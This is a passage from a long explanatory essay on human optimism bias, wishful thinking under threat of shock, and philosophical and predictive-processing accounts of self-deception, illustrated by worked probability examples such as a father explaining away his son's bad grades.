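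Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalyzed the data and rejected the conclusion. According to them, the main analysis overstated the amount of independent evidence because it didn't let the effect vary between participants, and the combined results in the supplement left out the fourth and largest experiment. When they included it, three of the four supplementary analyses no longer reached the 0.05 significance threshold. But their p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which are weak grounds for saying there was no effect, and the fourth analysis remained significant.

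Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment with 100 people and 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The true figures ranged from 10% to 70%, and participants could answer between 3% and 77%, so they had about as much room to overestimate as to underestimate. The main analysis found no difference between upward and downward revisions (p = 0.74). Three secondary analyses did find a difference. Two showed more learning from higher-than-expected figures, and one showed more learning from lower-than-expected figures, as Burton and colleagues had reported. The researchers had not preregistered the study, meaning they had not publicly committed to an analysis in advance.

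Garrett and Sharot deliberately changed the events and the scale from the old experiment to the new one. They attribute the earlier asymmetry to figures that averaged about 30% on a scale from 0 to 100. Critics have long made a similar argument, that a lopsided task makes unbiased people look biased. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the original finding arose this way.

Lopsided scales can't explain the whole difference. Sharot and colleagues used the balanced range in 2011, and their figures of 0.72 and 0.33 measure revision relative to the size of the error, so extra room to revise would not by itself make them differ. But their study didn't ask for people's estimates of the average, so it can't rule out the mistake with the woman in the village. Later studies did ask, and in the neutral-event experiment the critics' sorting would have changed the category of a quarter of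 the trials. That is hard to reconcile with Garrett and Sharot's claim in 2017 that few trials are affected.

An online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Burton and colleagues' work, by Garrett and Sharot in 2023, and records it as failed. An experiment designed jointly by both camps, as Discover proposed after the first critique, would be a stronger test. For now, the evidence favors a real asymmetry in how people revise estimates of their own risks of misfortune, mainly because the asymmetry remains when their revisions are compared with Bayesian ones. However, it is smaller and less certain than the 2011 figures suggest.

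### Optimism as a belief about evidence

Researchers in active inference have meanwhile treated the asymmetry as established. In *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025) explain it without requiring the agent to want anything. The agent is unsure whether it is in an "optimistic" or a "pessimistic" state, and its optimism level is the probability it gives to the optimistic one. In the optimistic state, it treats good outcomes as more precise evidence than bad ones, and in the pessimistic state it does the reverse.

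Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose an agent thinks a good and a bad future are equally likely. It expects good news 60% of the time if the future is good and 10% of the time if it is bad, and bad news otherwise. Good news is then six times as likely if the future is good (0.6/0.1), so it raises the probability of a good future from 50% to 86%. Bad news is only 2.25 times as likely if the future is bad (0.9/0.4), so it lowers the probability of a good future from 50% to 31%. The agent follows Bayes' rule both times, but its belief moves 36 percentage points after good news and 19 after bad.

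It matters that the agent distrusts bad news as well as expecting good news. An agent certain that a good future always brings good news would take a single piece of bad news as proof that the future was bad. Fisher and colleagues chose the precisions for their own model by trying a range of values and keeping those that best reproduced published results.

Fisher and colleagues' first simulation models how people might lose their optimism in childhood. It follows 200 agents through five simulated years of 52 weeks, in which events are pleasant or unpleasant and cause high or low bodily arousal. The agents can't change what happens to them. They start with an optimism of 0.8, because the researchers suppose that people and other animals are born optimistic. Agents that met more unpleasant events generally ended up less optimistic. One for which 98% of events were unpleasant finished at 0.07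 and learned to associate high arousal with the pessimistic state. Another, for which 56% were pleasant, finished at 0.86 and didn't learn that association. The share of unpleasant events was only loosely related to final optimism, which they attribute partly to early events counting for more, because the agent has little earlier experience to set against them.

In the second simulation, agents performed the belief-updating task in 70 runs of 70 trials. Their optimism was fixed, while their starting beliefs about good and bad outcomes varied at random. The bias toward learning from good news was largest at an optimism of 0.9, and more pessimistic agents learned more from bad news. The agents chose no actions and minimized only the free energy that governs perception, so they had no preferences, such as wanting to avoid cancer.

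For the third simulation, Fisher and colleagues modified a two-armed bandit, a gambling task in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown odds. The left arm wins or loses $4, and the right arm wins or loses $1. The agent can also stay out and neither win nor lose money. Each agent played 60 rounds and preferred winning to losing. These preferences were the same at every level of optimism.

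An agent with an optimism of 0.7 won the most, beating even the most optimistic agents. It tried both arms, settled on the left one and never stayed out. At 0.5, the agent kept playing but switched arms after losses. At 0.1, it tried both arms, lost money and stayed out for the remaining rounds, finishing with a net loss. The setting favored optimism because the risky arm paid best overall, but Fisher and colleagues warn that optimism is a poor guide where good outcomes aren't available. They give the example of someone who keeps fishing in a polluted river where all the fish have died.

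The bandit also shows why pessimism can last. An optimist who overrates the left arm keeps playing it and getting evidence about it, but a pessimist who doesn't play gets no further evidence about either arm. The pessimist is like the athlete who enters only minor events, except that the belief she avoids testing is pessimistic.

### What the simulations can support

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their model is in principle equivalent to some kinds of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a model of its surroundings to plan for reward and gets a bonus for gathering information. They chose active inference to match an earlier study and for convenience, because it already includes the information-seeking terms. Even a perfect fit between their agents and human participants would not show that brains minimize free energy, because an equivalent reinforcement learner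 would fit just as well.

The match with the updating task is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the precisions to produce it. They haven't fitted the model to individual participants, and they had no human results to compare with the bandit simulation. The simulations do show that an agent can discount bad news because it has a mistaken model of how reliable bad news is, so asymmetric learning need not come from a wish.

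This leaves open why the agent trusts good news more than bad. The model sorts outcomes into good and bad before the agent learns anything, and gives the two kinds different precisions. The agent might have learned to do this from a run of good experiences, in which case its optimism is an overgeneralization. Or it might distrust bad news because bad news is unpleasant, in which case its wishes have influenced the precision and the belief is motivated after all. The updating task can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that someone will raise her estimate from 10% to 14% when she should raise it further.

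In the simulated task, the news always matches the outcome, so an agent that discounts bad news ends up less accurate than it could be. This discounting fits the definition of self-directed error reduction if it lowers the agent's error as the agent itself measures it. If the forecast is about Alzheimer's disease, the error may not reappear for decades.

### Explaining away success

The evidence from the updating task is ambiguous about whether depression reverses this bias. Fisher and colleagues compare their agents with results that Garrett, Sharot and others published in 2014 for 14 healthy people and 15 people with major depression. The healthy group resembled the agent with an optimism of 0.9, and the depressed group resembled the one at 0.5, which favors neither kind of news. Psychologists call this depressive realism, which Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022) describe in *Is depression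 associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* as the idea that depressed people may have lost the rosy outlook of healthy people without becoming unduly pessimistic. If that is right, depressed people are not protecting a belief from evidence, at least in this task.

A different proposal, cognitive immunization, is that people reinterpret an experience that contradicts an expectation so that the expectation survives. For example, a student who expects to fail a test does well and decides that it was unusually easy, or that the examiner felt sorry for her. Suppose she expects a score of 40, with a variance of 100, and gets 80. If she treats the result as being as precise as her expectation, she should expect 60 next time. If she gives the result a variance of 900 because she thinks the test was easy, she should expect only 44. The agent that blamed its thermometer did the same calculation,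 but the student's conclusion isn't comforting.

Kube and colleagues, like Rief and Joormann, have suggested that people with depression need many positive experiences before they revise an established negative expectation. Healthy people seem to need far fewer. In one of the experiments in *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs*, people from the general population received positive feedback on their performance, and their improved expectations lasted at least two weeks. The paper's three experiments found no evidence that immunization affected how participants updated beliefs about themselves. This could be because immunization is specific to depression, or because it matters less than its proponents think. Only experiments with depressed people can show which explanation is right.

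Clark and Watson (2023), in *Modelling mood updating*, show how such a process could sustain itself. (Clark here is the psychiatric researcher James Clark, not the philosopher Andy Clark.) Their simulated agent has to infer whether its surroundings are stressful from signals of stress and pleasure inside its body. It can amplify or attenuate either kind of signal, or wait. A healthy agent sometimes attenuates signals that contradict its current belief, but it changes the belief when enough of them arrive. The depressed agent starts out very strongly expecting stress signals, whatever it does. After enough stress signals, it enters a loop in which it attenuates every pleasure signal until stress signals return and confirm its belief.

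Clark and Watson chose the probabilities by hand to illustrate their theory, so the loop shows that the theory is coherent but isn't evidence that depressed people's brains work this way. They also built a manic agent, which attenuates stress and keeps expecting pleasure, and an anxious one, which expects stress only weakly. Reward in their model means low surprisal, and it depends on certainty. The depressed agent, which is sure things will go badly, and the manic agent both earned less reward than the healthy agent but more than the anxious one.

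## Wishful perception under threat of an electric shock

The optimism studies asked people about distant misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, and nobody knows any one person's true risk of these. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used a threat seconds away and questions with known answers. In five experiments with 1,714 people, participants were worse at recognizing a pattern when it meant they might get an electric shock or lose money.

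### Left or right?

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch on a screen for 150 milliseconds and then said whether it tilted left or right. They knew before each trial which tilt carried a one in three chance of a shock during the eight seconds after they answered, and that the other tilt was safe. Their answers had no effect on the shocks. Each participant had set the strength of the shocks beforehand by rating test shocks until three in a row scored between 7 and 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10.

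The researchers switched the dangerous tilt between left and right, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. Someone who always reported the safe pattern would score 100, and someone with no bias would score 0.

Participants also stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%, under a payment rule that rewards honesty. The computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. When the number was no higher than the stated confidence, the participant won a prize if her answer was right. When it was higher, she won the prize with that percentage probability. Suppose she is 70% sure but says 90%, and the computer draws 80. She has a 70% chance of the prize instead of the 80% she would have had by answering honestly. The prize was €1 in some trials and €20 in others.

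The other experiments took place online. Participants faced the threat of losing money, were paid for correct answers in randomly chosen trials, and were not asked about their confidence.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
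| 3 | 426 | Overall lean of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority color among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing. The researchers are unsure why the effect varies so much, but suggest that people who volunteer for an experiment with shocks may mind them less than others do.

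A participant might report the safe pattern because she half believes that her answer controls the outcome. In a later questionnaire, 81% of respondents correctly said that only the pattern mattered. Their average bias of 8.3 points was not significantly different from the 9.7 points for everyone else. Fear might also make people careless, but that should lower their overall accuracy under threat. In the dot experiment, accuracy without a threat almost exactly matched the average for dangerous and safe patterns. The threat pushed answers toward safety, which raised accuracy for safe patterns and lowered it for dangerous ones.

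People may see a blur and favor the safe answer when unsure, so these results don't show that they see a left tilt as a right tilt. The bias also appeared when they had to combine eight patches in memory or compare numbers of dots, so eyesight is unlikely to fully explain it.

### Ambiguity, pay and effort

People were more biased when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, the bias was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. Bias was also greater for harder patterns in the next three experiments, which made them hard in different ways.

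Raising the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 usually didn't improve performance. In the first three experiments, larger bonuses made participants take longer to answer, and in the two that asked about concentration, participants said they concentrated harder. But they became neither more accurate nor less biased, perhaps because effort can do little to improve a glimpse after it has ended.

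In the dot experiment, effort could improve accuracy, because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Only 9% said they always counted, while 38% said they sometimes did and 53% never. Those who sometimes counted were less biased when the bonus was £10 than when it was £0.05. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because people chose whether to count, and the higher bonus did not significantly reduce bias across the whole group.

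Engelmann and colleagues estimate that in the second experiment, with an £8 bonus, wishful thinking about a loss pattern cost a participant about £0.87 on average, or ten minutes' pay on the recruitment platform. This estimate excludes the safe patterns, where the same bias made people more likely to win the bonus.

### Comfort before the outcome

Economists explain wishful thinking by anticipatory utility, the pleasure or discomfort that beliefs bring before anything happens. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) takes up the view of the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons that people care about the future only because anticipating it affects how they feel now. A participant who thinks she saw the safe pattern is more comfortable during the eight-second wait, although the shock is just as likely and will hurt just as much. Other experiments have found that people will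 pay to shorten the wait for a shock, which suggests that the waiting itself is unpleasant.

A comforting belief can harm people who act on it. Caplin and Leahy describe an example from Akerlof and Dickens (1982) in which a worker in a dangerous industry plays down the risk of an accident to feel less afraid, and then goes without safety equipment.

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, propose that people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over their lives, counting both anticipation and outcomes. They argue that some optimism is nearly always worthwhile because a small bias is noticeably comforting but makes decisions only slightly worse. The payment rule for confidence illustrates this. In the simplified version that Engelmann and colleagues analyze, being off by d costs half the prize times d squared. With a €20 prize, a distortion of 5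 percentage points costs 2.5 cents on average, and one of 10 points costs 10 cents. Doubling the distortion doubles the comfort but quadruples the cost, so only a small distortion is worthwhile.

Brunnermeier and Parker describe this calculation as hard-wired rather than conscious. They assume that people are unaware of it and so can't work back from their optimistic beliefs to the true probabilities.

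If people weigh comfort against the consequences of being wrong in this way, they should become less biased when accuracy pays more and more biased when the threat is worse. The results with bonuses gave little support for the first prediction. In the second experiment, raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which was not significant.

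Engelmann and colleagues started with a model of this trade-off, but to fit their results they propose another, in which self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit and is impossible beyond it. Clearer evidence lowers the limit. On this view, people don't weigh up how much to deceive themselves, and a bonus helps only if it leads them to get better evidence. This is close to Fisher and Hohwy's expectation that agents will have as many biases as reality allows.

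### A wish in the place of evidence

A simple formula illustrates how a wish could change a belief:

chosen probability ∝ honest probability × exp(β × utility)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the chosen probabilities must be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the wish affects the belief. Caplin and Leahy derive such beliefs by assuming that an agent maximizes its expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the honest belief. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, divided by β. Leahy (2017) writes out the solution.

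Suppose a shock has a utility of −1, no shock has a utility of 0, and β is 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from the experiments. If the honest probability of a shock is 50%, the chosen one is

0.5 × exp(−0.5) / (0.5 × exp(−0.5) + 0.5) = 0.38

An honest probability of 95% becomes 92%. The wish is equally strong in both cases, but it moves the uncertain belief by 12 percentage points and the confident one by only 3. This matches the finding that people are more biased about ambiguous patterns. If an outcome's honest probability is zero, it stays zero however attractive the outcome is.

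Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, then rescales the results. This formula does the same, but replaces the likelihood of the evidence with exp(β × utility), which represents the participant's wish. She ends up at 38%, as she would if she had noticed a real sign that was 1.65 times as likely when she was safe as when she was about to be shocked, so we can't tell from her belief alone whether it came from a wish or from evidence.

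If a participant gives less weight to a single glimpse of a dangerous tilt, she should be less confident, but she should still report danger unless something else favors safety. With eight patches, however, she could reach the safe answer by discounting only the unwelcome ones.

A negative β would make the shock seem more likely, raising an unbiased estimate of 50% to 62%. Mayraz (2011) designed a model of decision making to cover unrealistic pessimism as well as wishful thinking, and both appeared in the experiments. Most participants leaned toward the safe answer, but some leaned toward the dangerous one. These differences were not just noise, because in experiments 2 to 4 people's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

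### An unconscious wager

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes that wishes do not change the probabilities the brain calculates. In his account, the brain first uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior unconsciously. It then works out the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, and the person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest expected value.

In one of his examples, a person unconsciously assigns a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the opposite hypothesis has an expected value of only 2, she will believe in climate change despite thinking it improbable. Her confidence is the difference between the two expected values, 1.6.

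Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because the reward for believing, if God exists, is infinite. Pascal offered it as advice to follow consciously. Rigoli suggests that people already form many beliefs in a similar way without realizing it.

In Rigoli's model, wanting something to be true does not by itself make a person believe it. A shock hurts whether or not the person expected it, so the pain gives no reason to favor either belief. Only the consequences of holding the belief matter. Rigoli cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009) about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some are poisonous. Participants gave a higher probability that the child would pick a poisonous apple when they were told that the father could respond to their estimate by putting up a fence. Underestimating the danger is a worse mistake when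 someone can act to prevent it.

In the shock experiments, participants could not prevent the shock, so failing to recognize the dangerous pattern lost them only the chance of a bonus. Rigoli's model can accommodate the bias if feeling calmer during the wait counts as a benefit of believing that one is safe. The bias should also reverse if participants could cancel the shock by correctly reporting the dangerous pattern, because missing it could then lead to a shock they could have prevented. Engelmann and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which people could pay to avert the threat.

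Rigoli argues against models in which wanting an outcome raises its prior probability. Such models predict general optimism, and he finds the evidence for that mixed. But the reviews he relies on date from 1995 to 2009, and he doesn't discuss the shock experiments, which are some of the best evidence for wishful thinking. He acknowledges that there is less research on the consequences of mistakes than on optimism.

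### Dread or prediction error?

According to Rigoli, nobody has yet developed a theory of motivated reasoning based on predictive processing. The exponential formula suggests one way to start and why such a theory would be hard to test.

Suppose a participant's exact posterior probability of a shock is 50%, but she adopts a belief of 38%. Her free energy rises by 0.03, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs. She has accepted a slightly worse account of the evidence to feel less dread. But if her model already included a prior that made safety 1.65 times as likely as danger, 38% would be the exact posterior, and adopting it would minimize her free energy. She gives the same answers in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether she is reducing dread or prediction error.

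What happens after the answer doesn't settle the matter either. If a dangerous pattern brings a shock one time in three, an honest participant who thinks the pattern 50% likely expects a shock with a probability of 17%, and a wishful participant who thinks it 38% likely expects one with a probability of 13%. If 50% is correct, no shock comes in five trials out of six, and the wishful participant's surprisal on those trials is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the honest participant. When a shock does come, her surprisal is higher, at 2.07 instead of 1.79. Her average surprisal is 0.458, compared with 0.451 for the honest participant, a difference small enough to go unnoticed.

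The best evidence for the dread explanation is that more anxious participants tended to be more biased, but in the full sample this relationship was significant only at the 10% level. It is also hard to interpret, because if wishful thinking reduces anxiety, the people who are best at it should be calmer. Engelmann and colleagues point out that this would produce the opposite correlation. The experiments don't establish that biased answers made anyone feel better.

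The prediction-error explanation has trouble explaining why the bias did not reliably shrink with experience. A participant who simply overestimated how often safe patterns appear should become less biased as she experiences more losses. The bias did not change significantly over time in the second and fourth experiments, and it grew in the third. It fell by more than half in the shock experiment, but that change was not significant either. For the explanation to hold, the prior would have to stay much the same despite the losses, like the fixed preferences that designers give to active inference agents.

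The fifth experiment is hard to reconcile with either explanation. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a loss pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time a gain pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8. The loss group favored the safe pattern by about 14 points, but the gain group was about 5 points more accurate on the pattern that brought them nothing.

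If people distort beliefs to feel better, those hoping for a gain should also have been biased toward seeing it. The formula depends only on the difference between two utilities, so a gain worth 1 should raise an undistorted 50% estimate of the gain's probability to 62%. Comfort could still explain the results if dread is a much stronger motive than pleasant anticipation. The loss group reported more anxiety and the gain group more excitement, which fits this explanation to some extent.

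A theory in which people expect whatever they prefer makes the same wrong prediction. If people instead expect to keep what they have, losses and gains are both departures from the expected state, and people should favor the no-loss pattern in one group and the no-gain pattern in the other, as they did. This explanation is speculative, and Engelmann and colleagues suggest a simpler one, that participants were hedging. A participant who reports the no-gain pattern could still win the accuracy bonus if the gain doesn't come. The reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who have less reason to hedge. Researchers could remove the incentive to hedge by paying each person either for the patterns or for her accuracy, but never both. If people still favored the no-gain pattern, hedging could not be the explanation.

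## Self-deception in a father who explains away bad grades

Participants in the shock experiments had to hold a comforting belief for only eight seconds, but someone who is wrong about his own family may have to defend the belief against new evidence for years. Marchi and Newen (2022), in *Self-deception in the predictive mind*, describe four strategies by which people deceive themselves. They argue that predictive processing can model all four, assuming it can also account for motivation. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Why people deceive themselves*, which announced the paper, illustrates the strategies with a father who is convinced that his son is a good student and is then confronted with the son's bad grades.

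### What the father changes

He may start by reorganizing his beliefs. He accepts that the grades are bad but decides that the teacher explained the material poorly, or that the subject isn't very important.

Blaming the teacher can be reasonable. Suppose the father is 90% sure that his son is a good student and thinks there is a 20% chance that the teaching is bad. Suppose also that bad grades have the following illustrative probabilities.

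| | Good teaching | Bad teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Good student | 5% | 50% |
| Weak student | 70% | 90% |

By Bayes' rule, the bad grades should lower his confidence in his son from 90% to 63% and raise his suspicion of the teaching from 20% to 54%. But if he first uses the grades to conclude that the teaching was 80% likely to be bad, and then uses them again to judge his son, he counts the same evidence twice. His confidence in his son then falls only to 81%.

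He has distorted his belief about the teacher, so other evidence can bring the error back. If the teaching was bad, the rest of the class should have done badly too. Bad grades from a different teacher would lower an honest father's confidence that his child is a good student to 24%. The self-deceiving father would still be at 67%, but only if he blamed the new teacher just as readily. Deciding that the subject is unimportant protects his belief better, because it changes what he means by a good student, so no later grade in that subject can count against the belief.

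The other strategies keep him from learning the unwelcome fact. He can stay away from the parent-teacher conference, which changes the evidence he samples but not his beliefs or precisions. Nothing happens to change his 90% confidence, as with the athlete who entered only minor events. In active inference, he weighs how much the conference would reduce his uncertainty against the risk of hearing something far from what he prefers to hear. He stays home if the risk outweighs the reduction in uncertainty, so this explanation already relies on a preference.

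If the father hears about his son's problems only indirectly and hasn't seen the grades, he can doubt the source, which lowers the precision he gives to the news. According to *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind*, the brain ordinarily handles unreliable signals by learning in which contexts prediction errors tend to be trustworthy. Rumors do deserve less weight than a report card, so to tell whether he is deceiving himself, we would have to know whether he would be equally skeptical of a rumor that his son was top of the class.

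Finally, he can read an ambiguous fact favorably. A kind mathematics teacher gently suggests that the boy isn't coping. The father expects teachers to speak plainly when there is real trouble, so he takes the gentleness as a good sign. Low precision can't explain this, because a remark he considered worthless would leave his confidence at 90%. To become more confident, he needs a false belief about how teachers talk. If he thinks they are three times as likely to speak this way about a good student as about a weak one, his confidence rises to 96%. If they are actually three times as likely to speak this way about a weak student, it should fall to 75%.

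Newen considers these strategies harmless in the short term but always harmful later. His example is someone who doubts a new vaccine early in a pandemic and follows other precautions carefully. The same doubt becomes dangerous once it is clear that the side effects are limited. One could object that the early doubt is uncertainty in proportion to the evidence, not self-deception. The person starts deceiving himself when he doubts the vaccine just as much after the evidence has changed.

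### Whether he means to do it

Deceiving someone usually requires knowing something that the victim doesn't, which makes it hard to see how a person could do it to himself. Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers nevertheless intend to deceive themselves. The father would then be carrying out a plan to believe something he doesn't yet believe. In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) objects that people know their own plans, so the father would see through this one.

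In the philosopher Alfred Mele's "deflationary" account, the father doesn't intend to deceive himself. He wants his son to be a good student, and this desire biases how he gathers and weighs evidence until he arrives at a false belief. He need not also hold the true belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a self-deceived person may be fully confident, and that the lack of an intention doesn't excuse him, because people are often responsible for deceptions they didn't intend.

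Mele's account may be too broad. *The Overtone Model of Self-Deception* (Pliushch, 2017) applies to it a worry that Neil Van Leeuwen raised about a different theory. If a desire can trigger any bias, every bias is potentially self-deception and the term stops being useful. José Luis Bermúdez raises the selectivity problem. People often want something to be true without coming to believe it, so the father's desire doesn't explain why he deceives himself when other disappointed parents don't.

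Jurjako (2013), in *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*, replies that intentionalists also face the selectivity problem, and that requiring a psychological explanation to solve it is asking too much. *Self-deception and Selectivity* (2017) responds for the intentionalists that an account of how people form intentions can solve the problem, even in everyday cases. Both camps think the father has a motive, but they disagree about whether he has an intention.

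### Jurjako's dilemma

Predictive processing explains the mind in terms of predictions, prediction errors and precisions. *Predictive Processing, Self-Deception, and the Distinction Between Personal and Subpersonal Explanations* (Jurjako, 2021) argues that this leaves no separate category for desires, and that the theory can't adequately explain self-deception without one. *The explanatory limits of predictive processing* (Jurjako, 2021) grants that the theory can help explain some aspects of how self-deceptive beliefs form.

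High precision can explain why the father's belief in his son resists change, but not why he errs in the direction he would like, which a desire could explain. If the belief is precise enough, a few bad grades will hardly move it. A father who was equally sure that his son was a poor student would likewise explain away good grades, much as the student who expected to fail decided that her test had been easy. Newen describes the four strategies as ways for people to preserve their "established view of themselves and the world". This description fits both fathers, so it doesn't explain the direction of the first father's error either.

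Defenders of predictive processing can answer that the objection confuses two levels of explanation. A person as a whole deceives himself, whereas predictive processing describes "subpersonal" processes inside the brain. Similarly, a circuit diagram of a chess computer isn't faulty for leaving out bishops. Jurjako tests this answer against three views of how the levels are related.

The autonomist view is that we understand people, including the father, through their reasons and desires, and that these need not correspond to anything in a theory of the brain. This view protects predictive processing from the objection, but only by severely limiting what the theory can tell us about self-deception.

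Functionalists define a desire by its causal role, which some mechanism in the brain has to fill. The model would then need a mechanism that biases the father's errors toward good news about his son, and that would stop doing so if he no longer cared. On the co-evolutionary view, psychology and neuroscience develop together and correct each other, so researchers could revise the everyday idea of a desire, but the revised idea would still have to explain why he errs in that direction. Jurjako concludes that both views leave predictive processing open to the original objection.

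Jurjako (2019), in *Are intentions necessary for self-deception?*, denies the intentionalist claim that self-deception requires intentions, though he allows that predictive processing can perhaps treat an intention as a belief about what one will do. He also suspects that a full explanation would need psychological concepts that predictive processing lacks, such as personality traits.

### Finding room for the wish

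Marchi and Newen recognize that their argument depends on a satisfying theory of motivation, and they suggest building one on the distinction between an agent's model of the world and its model of itself. This might help because the son's grades are a fact about the world, but being the father of a good student may be part of how the man sees himself. If he protects his self-model more than his model of the world, he should resist bad news about his own son more than the same news about a neighbor's. But this protection would preserve an unflattering self-model just as well, so the theory would also have to explain why the model is flattering.

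*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues, 2014) suggests one answer, which is that a good self-image is itself a goal. They suggest that people infer their own traits from evidence, as they do other people's, and can prefer some self-images to others, just as the coffee drinker preferred coffee. Suppose a person is deciding whether to trust a partner with money. The partner might run off with it, but she gives that outcome a very low probability because it would imply "I am a fool".

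The father might likewise give a very low probability to hearing that he has misjudged his child, which would give him a good reason to skip the conference. But this explains why he avoids the conference better than it explains what he believes. In the usual design, an agent's goals don't affect its perception, so an agent holding the report card would believe the grades on it.

Moutoussis and colleagues discuss an experiment that comes closer to a distorted belief. El-Deredy and colleagues gave people painful stimuli, then gave them a placebo while secretly switching to stimuli that looked the same but didn't hurt. Later they switched back to the painful ones. For people who responded to the placebo, the model that best fitted their pain ratings predicted each rating from earlier ratings, without using the current sensation. The best-fitting model for non-responders used both.

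The father could be doing something similar if he consults only his own past opinions of his son. But the researchers had arranged for the placebo responders' past ratings to be comforting, and the same model would prolong a run of bad ratings just as well. Moutoussis and colleagues note that the model doesn't explain what the inference is for, so they turn to active inference and its goals.

Others dispute Jurjako's premise that predictive processing has no desires. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish two versions of the theory that philosophers tend to run together. "Humean" refers to David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without desires. In the "optimistic" version, an agent has favorable priors that resist revision, and it acts to make them true. They cite a similar account by Miller Tate (2021), in which a motivational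 state starts, guides and controls an action by causing the agent to predict the relevant sensations and direct attention to them.

A favorable prediction that resists revision fits the father's case well. It could lead him to help with homework and also keep him from accepting what the grades show. But Colin Klein has argued that the optimistic version has trouble with learning. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist revision, or a thirsty agent could drop it instead of drinking. Yet the agent has to revise it on learning that the water is contaminated.

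The "preference" version keeps goals out of perception. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It explores, finds only blue, and correctly concludes that its surroundings are blue, but it still prefers red. They argue that this preference is effectively a desire, because the agent uses it to choose between plans and doesn't revise it along with its beliefs. Proponents of predictive processing must therefore choose between a simple theory with only beliefs and a more complete one that includes desires.

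This is a good answer to the claim that predictive processing can't represent a wish, but it doesn't yet explain self-deception. The agent that wants red knows that everything is blue. Similarly, a father who wants his child to be a good student and knows the child isn't one is disappointed, not self-deceived. The preference counts as a desire because it is separate from the belief, but this separation also keeps it from distorting the belief. To explain a father who deceives himself, a theorist has to add some way for the preference to affect the belief, like the exponential formula for wishful belief or the unconscious wager that Rigoli proposed.

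Letting agents learn their preferences by counting what happens to them, like the coffee drinker during the shortage, doesn't help either. Junker and colleagues point out that such an agent ends up wanting whatever it expects. A father who learned this way would come to prefer bad grades after seeing enough of them.

### Keeping several hypotheses in play

So far the father has held a single false belief, but self-deceivers often behave as though they suspect the truth. He might boast about his son at dinner, change the subject when someone mentions exams, and quietly look up the price of a tutor. This kind of inconsistency is central to Pliushch's theory, which treats self-deception as a cluster of features: inconsistent behavior, a readiness to justify it, a feeling of tension, and, after the person gives up the belief, a sense of having known all along. The more of these features a case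 has, the more strongly it counts as self-deception.

By this standard, the brain misrepresents but does not deceive itself when it discounts signals from a resting arm just before moving it, because nobody feels torn about lifting an arm. Andy Clark mentions that this discounting can look like "an implausible kind of self-deception".

Pliushch starts from binocular rivalry, which occurs when an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. Viewers see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. On the predictive processing account, the brain expects only one object in any place, and whichever interpretation it adopts leaves the other eye's signals unexplained. The father also has two interpretations that can't both be true, and each leaves something unexplained. But his case lasts much longer, and Pliushch thinks the father explores both interpretations at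 once, without necessarily switching between them.

To explain how this could happen, she borrows Friston and colleagues' idea that the brain should keep some instability so it doesn't settle on an interpretation too early. An animal running from a predator toward a fork in the road can prepare for both paths until it reaches the fork. A self-deceiver has too much instability, so he keeps competing interpretations open after the evidence should have made him choose.

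She compares the result to a musical note. A violin and a voice sound different on the same note because each adds its own overtones, or higher frequencies, to the lowest one. The hypothesis the father would state if asked, that his son is doing well, is like the lowest frequency. His other hypotheses are like the overtones, and his experience depends on all of them together. He can therefore sound sincere and still feel uneasy. His behavior can be inconsistent because hypotheses below the level of the person don't have to be consistent with each other. One can make him boast while another leads him to look for a tutor.

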